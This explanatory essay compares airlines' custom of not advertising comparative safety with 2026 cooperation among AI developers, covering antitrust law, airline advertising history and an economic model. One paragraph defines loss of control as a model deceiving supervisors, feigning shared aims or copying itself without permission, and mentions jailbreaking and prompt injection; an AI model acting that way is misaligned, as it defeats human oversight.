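# The airline norm of not competing on safety, and whether AI developers share it

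## What is the airline norm, and why are AI developers compared with airlines?

Airlines compete on fares, schedules and comfort, but they very rarely tell passengers that they are safer than their rivals. They also share reports of their own errors and near misses in common databases, and have had little trouble with antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. In 2026 this arrangement became a reference point in the debate over artificial intelligence, because the companies building the most capable AI models wanted to cooperate on safety while competing for the same customers.

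On September 15, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told a briefing in Washington that his company had been working on safety for several weeks with two of its main competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He said such work had ample precedent, citing the airline industry, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, which is official permission for conduct that competition law might otherwise forbid. Airlines are already allowed to share sensitive information with one another for safety, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written three days before the briefing that certain safety conversations between rivals would need a narrow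 waiver, and on September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI down, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

Other people compared AI with aviation that year for other purposes. In June Amodei argued that the most advanced models, like airplanes, should have to pass technical tests and audits, overseen by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, asked whether AI companies might adopt the airlines' idea of success: "On time and haven't had a crash in who knows how long." Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, observed that airlines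 keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, whereas Amodei presents Anthropic as the company most committed to building AI safely, and so implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe.

That observation is in tension with Lehane's. He took his precedent from an industry whose members do not compete on safety and applied it to a group of companies in which at least one plainly does.

### What the norm covers

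The airline norm is the unwritten convention that an airline does not claim to be safer than its rivals. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, the economist Savage notes that airlines and their trade associations gladly publicise how much safer flying has become over the decades, and how much less risky it is than travel by land. But airlines usually avoid any allusion, in advertisements or press statements, to how their own safety record compares with a competitor's. Gioino states the convention more strongly, as a lesson never to associate the industry with the word "safety" in marketing material. That may be close to the truth for advertising, but it does not fit the trade associations' statements. The convention has roots in the advertising of the 1930s. Savage also identifies two kinds of market in which airlines do compete on real or imagined differences in safety.

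People arguing about the norm can easily confuse being safe, advertising safety, competing on safety and sharing safety data. An airline is safe to the extent that its flights are unlikely to crash, and it achieves this by spending on pilots, training, rest and maintenance, whether or not passengers hear about it. It advertises safety when it raises the subject with the public. For example, an airline that puts up a poster about flying being safer than driving is advertising safety, but it isn't taking passengers from other airlines.

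Competing on safety means trying to win business by being, or claiming to be, safer than a rival. An airline can do this without advertising, since its sales team can make the case privately to a company that buys travel for its staff. Safety data pooling means that rival firms put incident, near-miss or test data into a shared store so they can all learn from it.

The norm restrains only comparative claims about safety. It does not require airlines to pool safety information, and an airline's silence does not show how safe it is. In principle, an industry could compete on safety claims and still pool information, or do neither. Airlines pool information and avoid the claims. Savage reports that independent statistical analysis usually finds no distinguishable difference in safety between peer airlines in the same region and segment of the business, so an airline that wanted to break the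 norm would often have little it could honestly claim.

### What "safety" means in the two industries

In commercial aviation, "safety" has a fairly precise meaning. Savage writes an airline's level of safety as *S*, so the probability of an incident on an average flight is 1 − *S*. A factor α adjusts that probability for the route, upwards for difficult terrain or a poorly equipped airport. If θ is the loss a passenger attaches to being in a crash, the risk lowers the trip's value to that passenger by θα(1 − *S*). All passengers prefer a higher *S*, but they differ in θ, and so in how much they would pay for it. On this account, safety is one quality of a flight among several, like departure frequency or legroom. Passengers bear most of the risk, and they chose the airline and bought the ticket, although a crash can also kill crew and people on the ground.

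A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually exemplified by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several large technology companies also belong to this group. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which they already share some safety information voluntarily. For these companies, "safety" covers at least four concerns.

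Misuse is the use of a model by someone who means harm, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Work against misuse includes work against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into doing what its developer has tried to prevent. Loss of control is the danger that a model escapes human oversight, whether by deceiving its supervisors, pretending to share their aims, or copying itself without permission. Felstead classes both as catastrophic risks, along with the theft of a model by outsiders. The mandatory testing that Amodei proposed in June 2026 had much the same scope. It would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

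Businesses want a reliable model, meaning one that does the task correctly and does not follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document, an attack known as prompt injection. Protection of minors includes age checks, parental controls and limits on what a chatbot will discuss with a child.

Customers have a more direct stake in some of these concerns than in others. A hospital that buys a reliable model benefits from that reliability itself, much as a passenger benefits from choosing a safe airline, and a parent has an obvious reason to prefer a product that treats children carefully. Customers may also care about the risk of an engineered disease, but its victims would mostly be people who bought nothing from the developer. Developers can therefore compete hard on reliability and hardly at all on catastrophic risks, and saying that they "compete on safety" can hide this difference.

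AI safety data can also reveal more about a company's commercial plans than airline safety data. A rival developer could learn a good deal about a coming product from a report that an unreleased model has become skilled at breaking into computer networks, but a report that a tired crew lined up with the wrong runway doesn't help a rival airline predict next year's fares. Lawyers call information about coming products competitively sensitive, a term that covers prices, product plans and other facts that would help rivals to compete less hard if they shared them. In AI, the same document can contain the results of a safety test and the details of a product plan.

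### The antitrust rules

The US statute that matters most is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, passed in 1890, which makes agreements in restraint of trade illegal. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Because the offence requires an agreement, Section 1 does not cover a developer that decides alone to delay a model. Felstead explains that it also does not cover companies that watch and follow one another without any understanding between them.

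Under the per se rule, courts condemn some kinds of agreements between competitors without weighing their effects. These are typically agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, which harm competition so reliably that courts presume the harm. Courts judge most other agreements, and most antitrust cases, under the rule of reason, which means they examine the facts and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring civil cases, so customers can still sue a company that has reassured the federal agencies.

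Which antitrust test applies depends heavily on what "working together on safety" means. Felstead lists forms of cooperation ranging from disclosing incidents and near misses, through joint testing and common technical standards, to an agreed pause in development when a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreed pause looks like a restriction of output, so courts could condemn it under the per se rule. They would ordinarily judge an exchange of incident reports under the rule of reason. The airline practice that Lehane invoked is an exchange of information, so it can help justify sharing incident reports but not agreeing to slow down.

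Antitrust law bears on safety because firms compete on quality as well as price, and safety is a part of quality. The Supreme Court addressed this point in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) recounts that the dispute concerned a rule in the society's code of ethics that banned engineers from bidding against one another on price. According to the text of the opinion on FindLaw, the society defended the ban by arguing that pressure to offer the lowest price would lower the quality of engineering, and that giving contracts to the lowest bidder regardless of quality would endanger public health and safety.

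The Court rejected this defence. It reasoned that competition improves every element of a bargain, including "quality, service, safety, and durability", in a passage quoted in Bona's *Classic Antitrust Cases*. It also held that judges may not inquire whether competition in a given trade is good or bad, because Congress has already decided that question. So if buyers choose partly on safety, an agreement that leaves each firm with less reason to be safer than the others can harm competition even when prices do not change. Rivals may still defend their cooperation on the ground that it makes their products better, which benefits competition, but not on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one respondent cited the ruling as arguably barring any trade of lost competition for safety benefits.

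Airlines have no general exemption from these rules. In the speech *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry*, Kallay (2025), a senior Justice Department official, quoted the same 1978 decision while describing how the department had broken up an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue that shared revenue and coordinated capacity. The Transportation Department can grant antitrust immunity to alliances between airlines of different countries, but the coordination Kallay described in those alliances concerned prices, schedules and revenue. If Lehane's precedent is a good one, it must therefore be because of something about safety data and how airlines handle them.

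### The argument behind the comparison

In the remarks that reached the press, Lehane offered the precedent without explaining why the law tolerates it. One natural explanation starts from the airline norm:

1. An airline has little to gain from being, or claiming to be, safer than its rivals. Its competitive stake in safety, the amount of business it can win or lose through differences in safety, is small.
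2. Sharing safety data therefore threatens little competition, because airlines were not using safety to take passengers from one another anyway.
3. Antitrust enforcers and courts therefore leave the sharing alone.

AI developers use safety as a selling point. Gioino reports that, in Amodei's account, Anthropic's safety-first positioning has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than those of competitors, a kind of claim that airlines avoid. Suppose that such a company discovers a cheap and effective defence against jailbreaks. Putting the method in a common store would make every developer's users safer, but the company would lose its lead over competitors and have less reason to fund the next discovery. A court applying the rule of reason would have to take that loss seriously, which it might not have to do for airlines. On this view, AI developers may face more legal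 difficulty than airlines in sharing safety work.

The explanation is plausible, but each part of it needs evidence. Passengers may care a great deal about safety but be unable to tell which airlines are safer, in which case the small stake reflects poor information and could grow if the information improved. Enforcers may tolerate the airlines' pooling for reasons that have little to do with the stake, such as the regulator's role in it or the absence of prices from the reports. And even if a small stake is enough to protect pooling from antitrust law, a large stake does not necessarily make pooling unlawful. Companies that compete hard over some quality of their products can still lawfully share information about it if the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

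## Where did the norm come from, and how well do airlines keep it?

In the 1930s and 1940s, airlines still promoted their safety records openly to win over people who preferred not to fly. Early passengers had good reason to be afraid. Crashes killed 61 people in the United States in 1929, which would be about 7,000 deaths a year at today's passenger numbers, according to *Why safety isn’t safe*, Fly the Branded Skies' essay on the history of airline advertising.

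Airlines also tried to keep reminders of crashes out of their advertisements. Gioino, citing the historian Richard Popp, reports that by the 1930s they followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Popp's study, *Commercial pacification*, describes how the American advertising industry treated fear of flying as a marketing problem from the 1920s to the 1970s. The problem lasted because new aircraft and airports kept adding capacity, which airlines had to fill with new flyers. The campaigns drew on the ideas that the fear was feminine and that it was a symptom of an underdeveloped psyche. An advertiser who believed either would have seen little point in answering the fear with accident statistics.

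In 1942 John Frederick, a marketing professor at the University of Texas, wrote that surveys showed fear was the main thing keeping people from flying, with cost a distant second. He advised the airlines to pool their resources to inform the public about commercial aviation. A joint effort made sense because a person too frightened to fly was a lost customer for every airline.

An airline could follow both the picture rules and Frederick's advice and still advertise a better safety record than a rival's. But the industry already believed that reminding people of danger drives customers away from every airline, and the airline norm rests on that belief. The ban on comparisons probably grew out of it, though it is hard to say when.

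Pacific Air Lines tested the belief in 1967. It hired the comedian and advertising writer Stan Freberg, and on April 28 it ran a frank full-page advertisement about fear of flying in the *New York Times*. Within days the airline's vice president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs. Pacific merged with two other carriers for reasons that had little to do with advertising, although a popular story wrongly claims that the advertisement bankrupted it two months later. Freberg's text offended people by mentioning fear, but it did not claim that Pacific was safer than any other airline. It therefore broke a wider habit of not mentioning danger at all, as did several of the best-known "breaches" of the airline norm.

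### What airline spokesmen said in 1989

By 1989 several large airlines had a policy of saying little about safety. A run of accidents had put the subject on the front pages, and in one poll 64% of Americans said that flying had become less safe over the previous five years. The Holmes Report, a public relations trade publication, asked airline spokesmen how they handled it. "What you do about safety is you do it; you don't talk about it," said Al Becker, director of external communications at American Airlines. American's advertising focused on the skill and training of its pilots and mechanics, and left readers to infer that the airline was safe.

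Some competitors objected even to that, and one called American "a company that's riding for a fall." Delta's public relations manager said his airline had never sought coverage of safety and preferred to answer questions when asked. El Al, the Israeli airline, had a strong reputation for security, but its New York agent compared boasting about security to issuing a challenge. The airline relied instead on what passengers could see, such as its guards and its two-hour check-in.

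Bill Jackman of the Air Transport Association, the trade body for US airlines, said many of its members did not think it appropriate to talk about safety independently. "It's not unheard of, but historically it is unusual," he said, because an airline that talks about safety and then has an accident looks worse than one that said nothing. The association spoke for them instead, mostly by publicising government statistics that compared flying with other ways to travel. Frederick had recommended something similar in 1942. Jackman did make one comparison between airlines, saying that flying with American carriers was safer than flying with international ones, some of which competed with his members for passengers.

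In 1991 Robert Crandall, the chief executive of American, one of the country's largest airlines, said publicly that he was ready to compete on safety if the data became available. He told the Association of National Advertisers that airlines should drop the idea that it's fine to compete on ham sandwiches and wine but "it's not nice to talk about the quality of airline maintenance." He said American had already drawn up storyboards for a commercial, to run if the Federal Aviation Administration ever began publishing safety statistics for individual airlines. American never made the commercial.

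### Airlines that advertised safety anyway

The most famous case is Pan Am, which ran advertisements to reassure passengers in the late 1980s, when terrorists were threatening American airliners on Atlantic routes. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert interviewed in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015), recalled that Pan Am had presented itself as both the safest and the most secure airline. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Winn believes the bombing finally convinced airlines to stop bragging about safety.

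That overstates Lockerbie's role in creating the norm. Jackman, speaking only months after the bombing, described the reticence as long-standing, and the picture rules were then about fifty years old. At least three airlines still tried safety advertising in the thirteen years after the bombing. Lockerbie more likely gave the industry a vivid example of a danger it already knew about. Steven Fink, a crisis management expert, described that danger in 1994: "To talk about safety in ads is to play Russian roulette."

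USAir advertised its safety out of necessity after a string of crashes in the 1990s, with a campaign about the new measures it was taking to improve its record. *Saturday Night Live* parodied the campaign in a sketch that ended with the jingle "We learn something from every crash." USAir did not strictly break the airline norm, because it compared itself only with its own past. Its passengers already had the crashes in mind, which may be why it thought it had less to lose by raising the subject.

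Kiwi International Air Lines came closer to attacking a rival. After ValuJet, another discount carrier, had a heavily publicized crash in 1996, the public began to lump the two companies together. Kiwi ran advertisements about its own "perfect safety record," which readers could compare with the recent news about ValuJet. Fly the Branded Skies reports that the Federal Aviation Administration shut Kiwi down for safety violations a few years later. Kiwi's lack of accidents was weak evidence that it was complying with the rules, since a small airline can go years without a crash by luck.

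These cases probably overstate how often such advertising ends badly, because they are retold as cautionary tales and a safety campaign that no disaster followed would be easy to forget. They also don't show that the advertising itself drove passengers away, because a bomb, a series of crashes and a regulator's order would each have seriously harmed an airline that had never mentioned safety.

### The four-engine argument

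The best-documented breach came from an aircraft manufacturer. In 1999, while losing sales of its four-engined A340 to Boeing's twin-engined 777, Airbus published an advertisement showing a jet over a stormy ocean. In the caption, Airbus told readers that over the middle of the Pacific they would want to be "in the middle of four engines." In Slate's *The Aviation Industry Can’t Give In to the Temptation to Compete*, the aviation analyst Aboulafia (2020) writes that the advertisement angered airlines, the customers Airbus was trying to win. Gordon Bethune, the head of Continental Airlines, told Airbus that it "makes it more unlikely we would put our confidence in you or your products." Airbus withdrew the advertisement.

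The trade publication FlightGlobal covered the quarrel at the time in *Continental boss hits out at Airbus A340/ETOPS campaign*. (ETOPS is the set of rules under which twin-engined aircraft may fly routes far from the nearest airport.) Bethune's anger is easy to understand, because an advertisement of this sort reflects on every airline that flies the other type of aircraft, and those airlines would still have to sell seats on it. He could also retaliate by buying his planes elsewhere, an option that passengers and rival airlines lack.

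Two years later, Virgin Atlantic took up the same argument. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ran an open letter from its chairman, Richard Branson, in British newspapers, according to *Virgin Breaks Taboo and Talks About Safety in Ads* (2001), a *Wall Street Journal* story that the user wigstheone copied to the travel forum FlyerTalk. Branson told travellers that Virgin had one of the youngest fleets in the world and flew only four-engined planes on intercontinental routes. He said Virgin spent more than other airlines by doing this, but that it increased passengers' confidence. He also described the new bullet-proof cockpit doors and the X-raying of all luggage, and ended by saying that Virgin's safety record "rivals any airline in the world."

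The last phrase is a claim to be as good as anyone. The engine passage goes further, because it encourages passengers to think less of airlines that cross oceans on two engines. Keith McMullan of the consultancy Aviation Economics expected the campaign to be extremely effective because he thought Branson was telling a nervous public what it wanted to know.

Branson was still making the case in July 2002, when he took delivery of Virgin's first A340-600. He said the plane could complete an Atlantic crossing if one engine failed, whereas a twin-engine plane would have to divert to somewhere like Iceland. He also said that almost a fifth of long-haul passengers in Virgin's market research clearly preferred four engines. Harrison (2002) reported in *Branson attacks Boeing's Sonic Cruiser* that Airbus had just begun a £5 million campaign with the slogan "4 Engines 4 Long Haul". The slogan left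 out the storm and any mention of danger, but according to Slate, the industry roundly denounced this version too.

Airbus tried the argument twice despite the first reaction, and Branson kept using it for at least eight months. Both thought some customers would respond to a safety difference they could easily see and count. Passengers can't see an airline's standard of maintenance so easily. Neither slogan helped passengers judge whether four engines really were safer.

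### Silence when a rival is in trouble

Airlines have kept the norm best when breaking it would have been easy. In November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed near Kennedy airport in New York. *USA Today* later ran a front-page story suggesting that Airbus might have known for a long time about possible defects in the tail. No other US passenger airline flew the model, so American's competitors could truthfully have advertised that they didn't fly it. In BootsnAll's *Volvo of the skies*, the pilot and columnist Patrick Smith notes that none of them raised the subject.

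Smith attributes the norm to every airline knowing that the next crash could be its own. He writes, "Protocol permits any airline call itself safe. Just not safer." He also notes that an airline can hint at safety without breaking this rule. JetBlue advertised its "New Planes", which might mean clean carpets and better screens or might mean a lower risk of mechanical failure, and Smith doubts that JetBlue minded which way people took it. Savage, who says the industry sees open comparisons of crash rates as "somewhat unseemly", lists mentioning the experience of an airline's mechanics as another way to hint at safety. Many airline commercials feature pilots and ground crews for the same reason.

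Manufacturers behaved much the same way during the crisis over Boeing's 737 Max, which regulators grounded in 2019 after two crashes. Aboulafia wrote in 2020 that nobody in the industry, including Airbus and the airlines that had chosen not to buy the plane, had alluded to Boeing's problems in a sales pitch. Private conversations between salesmen and airlines would leave no public trace, so his account is better evidence about advertising than about private sales talks.

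Aboulafia thought the Covid-19 pandemic would strain the norm more than any crash had, because airlines had always competed on seat width and privacy, which were now matters of health. A budget airline might advertise its air filters, or a private jet company might suggest that people avoid boarding a plane with hundreds of strangers. He urged the industry to agree on common standards for hygiene and spacing, and said any airline that wanted to exceed them should do so quietly, without charging more or trying to gain market share.

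### How many airlines mention safety at all

*Is aviation safety shameful thing*, by Mäkelä and Porjo, is one of the few attempts to count how many airlines tell customers about their safety work. Mäkelä looked quickly through the websites of 83 major airlines, to imitate an ordinary customer. He gave credit for any concrete description of what the airline does, including information about engineering or maintenance that never used the word "safety", but not for a bare statement that safety was the airline's priority. Only 35% of the airlines passed this fairly easy test.

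None of the nine US airlines passed, and only two of the sixteen low-cost carriers did. Many of those that passed came from developing countries with poor safety records. Two of the fullest safety sections belonged to Garuda Indonesia and Pakistan International Airways, both of which the European Union had once barred from its airspace. These airlines apparently thought that passengers already doubted their safety, in which case saying nothing would not have protected them. But British Airways, Air Canada and All Nippon Airways also had long safety sections, so a bad reputation cannot be the whole explanation.

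Porjo then checked whether 46 airlines mentioned their own accidents on their websites. Of the 37 that had had a fatal accident, 10 mentioned it, usually in a short paragraph of a financial statement or press release. He found no strong link between an airline's openness and its size, its revenue or the wealth of its home country. The two men concluded that an airline's openness about safety is a business decision and that nothing outside the company forces it either way.

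The survey is small and informal, it dates from about 2012, and one person made the judgements in each part. It also measures something broader than the airline norm, because an airline can describe its maintenance programme without claiming to be better than other airlines. Even so, it is some evidence against the view that the whole industry avoids talking about safety. About a third of large airlines were willing to discuss safety with customers in some detail, and complete silence was more typical of American airlines than of airlines worldwide.

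### Rankings and audits

Outsiders make the comparisons that airlines avoid. In 2011 *U.S. News and World Report* ranked eight major US airlines by safety, using incidents per flight. *A Grain of Salt* (Donoghue, 2011), an editorial in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, advised the top-ranked airlines not to accept the praise, because they would also be accepting the method and would find it harder to object when the next journalist's ranking went against them. Donoghue also thought the method was poor, since it left out injuries from turbulence, which he considered a fair sign of how carefully an airline operates. He admitted that the praise would be "mighty tempting", which suggests that he did not count on airlines to keep the norm without a reminder.

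Companies that rate airlines today disagree about whether to rate safety. Airline Ratings' *Airline safety ratings and awards* presents its scores as a service to the public and the industry, and the company believes safety should be "visible, acknowledged, and celebrated." Skytrax, which rates airlines for service, refuses to publish a worldwide safety rating because it thinks no accurate formula would work across the whole industry, so a rating could mislead people. It still assesses how consistently cabin and airport staff follow safety standards, and it refers readers to the register of airlines that have passed an audit by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the trade body for the world's airlines.

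Airline Ratings also uses this audit. In 2018, after consulting the industry, it gave the audit more weight in its seven-star system (Thomas, 2018, *Airline Safety Rating System upgraded by AirlineRatings.com*). Passing now earns an airline two stars. This part of the score can't separate two large airlines that have both passed, which is the choice most passengers on a busy route face.

IATA, a trade body whose members must pass its audit, publishes accident rates that compare airlines on its audit register with airlines off it. IATA (2023) reported 0.70 accidents per million flights in 2022 for airlines on the register, against 2.82 for the rest. For 2025 the rates were 0.98 and 2.55, according to intravelreport (2026). The gap does not show how much the audit itself contributes, since well-run airlines in well-regulated countries may be more likely to take it. But IATA is still publicly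 saying that some airlines are safer than others. It gives the rate for audited airlines as a group, not for each airline, so no member looks worse than another.

In *Gentlemen's Agreement* (Voss, 2010), the president of the Flight Safety Foundation wrote that airlines had always had an understanding not to criticize one another's safety efforts, and that it might soon end. He was concerned that airlines doing only what regulations require could undercut on cost the many leading airlines that do far more. He wanted the industry to set higher standards and publicly criticize any airline that refused to meet them. Aboulafia also wanted common standards, but he thought public criticism of other airlines would damage confidence in all of them.

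### A custom, a habit or an agreement?

The norm strictly rules out attacking a rival's safety but puts few limits on other safety claims. US airlines did not criticize American Airlines' A300, even though they had an easy and truthful line to use against it. But airlines have promoted their own safety records, hinted at safety by advertising their mechanics and new planes, and accepted comparisons between audited and unaudited carriers or between US and foreign ones. Established airlines in rich countries also seem to follow the norm more closely than newcomers or airlines with a reputation to repair.

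Aboulafia calls the norm an unwritten rule, Smith calls it a protocol and Voss calls it a gentlemen's agreement, but none of them cites a written version. One might yet turn up in the files of the Air Transport Association, or of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US air fares and routes before deregulation. Aviation bodies sometimes put similar advice in writing. For example, ATAG, an industry coalition, warns in a guidebook on environmental claims that marketing against competitors on climate action risks undermining the collective effort, although it welcomes a competitive spirit in cutting emissions.

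Most of the silence about safety seems to be a commercial habit. The spokesmen of 1989 explained it by what would happen to their own airline after a crash, and that worry would keep an airline quiet whatever its rivals did. Crandall's speech also suggests this, since he probably wouldn't have announced his storyboards to a room full of advertisers if he had felt bound by a promise to other airlines. However, spokesmen would not have told a reporter about a secret agreement if there had been one.

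The rule against comparisons is a custom with some social pressure behind it, because other companies react when somebody breaks it. When Bethune rebuked Airbus, he threatened to withhold business, and the criticism of the 2002 slogan shows that he was not alone. These cases don't show that airlines promised each other to follow the rule, and Voss's phrase is too loose to prove that they did. Whether a court could infer an agreement from such a custom depends largely on whether each airline had its own reasons to stay silent.

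## Why does it not pay an airline to say it is safer?

Airlines mostly compete on things other than safety, even though safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight and standard economic theory predicts that they should compete on it. When two firms sell identical products, customers buy the cheaper one, and the firms undercut each other until neither earns a profit. They can avoid this by offering different levels of quality, since customers who care most about quality will pay extra for it and the others will take the cheaper version. To explain why airlines don't do this with safety, Savage sets out a model in which differences in safety are profitable, then checks which of its assumptions fail in practice.

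### A market where safety pays

The model has two airlines flying one route at the same times and with the same comforts. Airline 1 is safer than airline 2 and charges more. As before, *S* is a flight's chance of avoiding a crash and θ is a passenger's loss from being in one. If the trip itself is worth *v* to the passenger and the fare is *p*, the passenger's net benefit from flying with airline 1 is

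*U*₁ = *v* − θ(1 − *S*₁) − *p*₁

The formula for airline 2 is the same, with *S*₂ and *p*₂. Passengers choose whichever airline gives them more, or don't fly if both results are negative. Setting the two formulas equal identifies the passenger who is indifferent between the airlines:

θ₀ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (*S*₁ − *S*₂)

A passenger is indifferent between the two airlines when θ, the value they place on avoiding a crash, equals the price gap divided by the safety gap. For example, if the safer airline charges $1 more and its crash risk is lower by one in ten million, the indifferent passenger values avoiding a crash at $10 million. Passengers with a higher θ choose the safer airline and those with a lower θ choose the cheaper one, so both airlines can find customers.

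Savage then works out what fares the airlines would charge. He assumes that everyone flies and that passengers' values of θ range evenly from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. If a seat costs airline 1 *c*₁ to provide, its profit is its margin on each ticket, *p*₁ − *c*₁, multiplied by the number of passengers whose θ is above θ₀. A higher fare raises the margin but also raises θ₀, which sends some passengers to airline 2. Airline 2 faces a similar trade-off. If each airline sets the best fare it can given the other's fare, the two fares settle at

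*p*₁ = (2*c*₁ + *c*₂ + (2*b* − *a*)(*S*₁ − *S*₂)) / 3

*p*₂ = (*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ + (*b* − 2*a*)(*S*₁ − *S*₂)) / 3

The last term in each formula is what the airlines gain from being different. If the airlines are equally safe, their costs are also the same and both fares fall to cost. As the safety gap grows, both margins grow, provided the extra safety doesn't cost more than passengers will pay for it. The safer airline earns more per ticket, but its rival also gains because they no longer compete for the same customers. An airline that expects this should differ from its rival as much as it can.

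The result also depends on passengers valuing safety differently. The less safe airline makes money only if the most cautious passengers value safety roughly twice as highly as the least cautious. Savage knows of no survey that has measured this, but he expects passengers to vary widely, since people differ in whether they wear bicycle helmets or pay for safer cars.

Until 1978 the government set US airlines' fares. An airline that can't charge more for extra safety, or less for a bit more risk, does best by offering the level of safety the average passenger wants, so airlines had a good reason to be about equally safe. They have set their own fares since then, so on this theory they should have come to differ more in safety.

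### What a safer flight is worth

The sums are small even if all the assumptions hold. Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight in the traditional rich countries was about 1 in 14 million between 2000 and 2007. At that risk, someone who flew once a day would go an average of 38,000 years before dying in a crash, according to INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010).

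US regulators put a price on such risks using the value of a statistical life. If a million people would each pay $14 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay $14 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. An airline that halved a risk of 1 in 14 million would remove a risk of 1 in 28 million, which is worth $14.2 million divided by 28 million, or about 50 cents a ticket.

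Flying has become safer since Barnett made that estimate. MIT News reported that he put the risk in the safest group of countries at 1 in 33 million boardings for 2008 to 2017. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, also from MIT News, reports that he and Jan Reig Torra put it at about 1 in 80 million for 2018 to 2022. At that level, halving the risk is worth about nine cents.

Savage's formulas show how much of this value an airline could keep. Suppose passengers' values of θ run from $7 million to $21 million, and one airline's crash risk is 1 in 14 million and the other's is half that. The safer airline would earn a margin of about 42 cents a ticket, before subtracting its share of the extra cost of being safer. The less safe airline would earn about 8 cents a ticket, plus a third of what it saved by spending less on safety.

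Passengers may put a higher value on air safety than the official figure, which applies to all kinds of transport. If they would pay ten times that figure to avoid death in a plane crash, halving the older risk would be worth about $5. An airline would welcome an extra $5 from each passenger, but could charge it only if passengers could tell that its flights were safer.

### Why accident records don't help

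Passengers can compare fares, timetables and legroom in minutes, but they cannot tell how likely a crash is. Flying regularly teaches them little about this, because almost every flight lands safely whichever airline operates it. Savage points out that passengers may also not survive the flight on which they discover that an airline is unsafe.

Accident records are a poor guide to which airline is safer because crashes are so rare. Suppose that two airlines each make a million flights a year, and that one crashes once in 14 million flights on average while the other crashes half as often. (For illustration, this uses Barnett's figure for a passenger's risk of death, which is somewhat lower than the rate of fatal crashes because some people survive them.) The less safe airline has about a 49% chance of going ten years without a crash, and the safer one has about a 70% chance. There is a 34%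 chance that both have perfect records, and a 15% chance that only the safer airline has a crash, which would make it look less safe.

Waiting longer would not help, because an ordinary statistical test would need about 45 crashes at the less safe airline to detect the difference reliably, which would take more than 600 years. At a crash rate of 1 in 80 million, the records would be even less informative: the less safe airline would have an 88% chance of a decade without a crash, and the safer one 94%.

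Real airlines' records are just as unhelpful. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a 1990s study of the Federal Aviation Administration's safety data, ranked eight major US airlines by death risk over three overlapping decades. A different airline came first each time, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two decades. *Airline Safety*, a 1979 analysis of 58 airlines, had already found that the records of 18 US domestic airlines differed less than would be expected by chance. So even if the agency had published the statistics Robert Crandall of American Airlines was waiting for in 1991, they probably wouldn't have supported his commercial.

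Less serious events are more common, but they do not seem to predict fatal ones. Barnett compared major US airlines between 1990 and early 1996 and found that those with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower death risk. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. The study reporting this result warns against taking it literally, since nobody thinks that serious accidents make an airline safer. But an airline could not honestly advertise a low number of incidents as evidence that its passengers were less likely to die. Service quality is not a dependable guide to safety either. Savage cites research that found no link between complaints and safety at nine major US airlines, although there was one among regional airlines.

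An airline knows far more about its safety than its passengers do, but even the airline cannot measure its own crash probability. It controls things like training, maintenance and the number of checks that could catch a mistake before it causes a disaster. Most accidents require several of these defences to fail at once, so the effect of adding or removing one is hard to predict. Its managers might sincerely believe that the airline is safer than a competitor but have no way to prove it.

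Airlines therefore have easier ways to stand out from competitors. A passenger can check for a more convenient departure or a wider seat before buying, and either gives an airline some protection from price competition.

If passengers couldn't recognise extra safety at all, no airline could charge for it, and all of them would cut safety to the cheapest level. That level is above zero because crashes are expensive for airlines whatever passengers think. Savage writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as *e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*, where *e*(*S*) is what it spends on prevention and *D* is what a crash costs it in damage, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost business. The total is lowest where a little more prevention costs exactly as much as it saves in expected crash costs.

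Poor information gives an airline more reason to be less safe than its rivals than to be safer. If it quietly cuts maintenance, it saves money immediately, can charge the same fares and may go years without a crash. An airline close to bankruptcy has the most to gain from this. In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) describes her study of 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year, and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist among the largest.

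### The safety floor and the fear of flying

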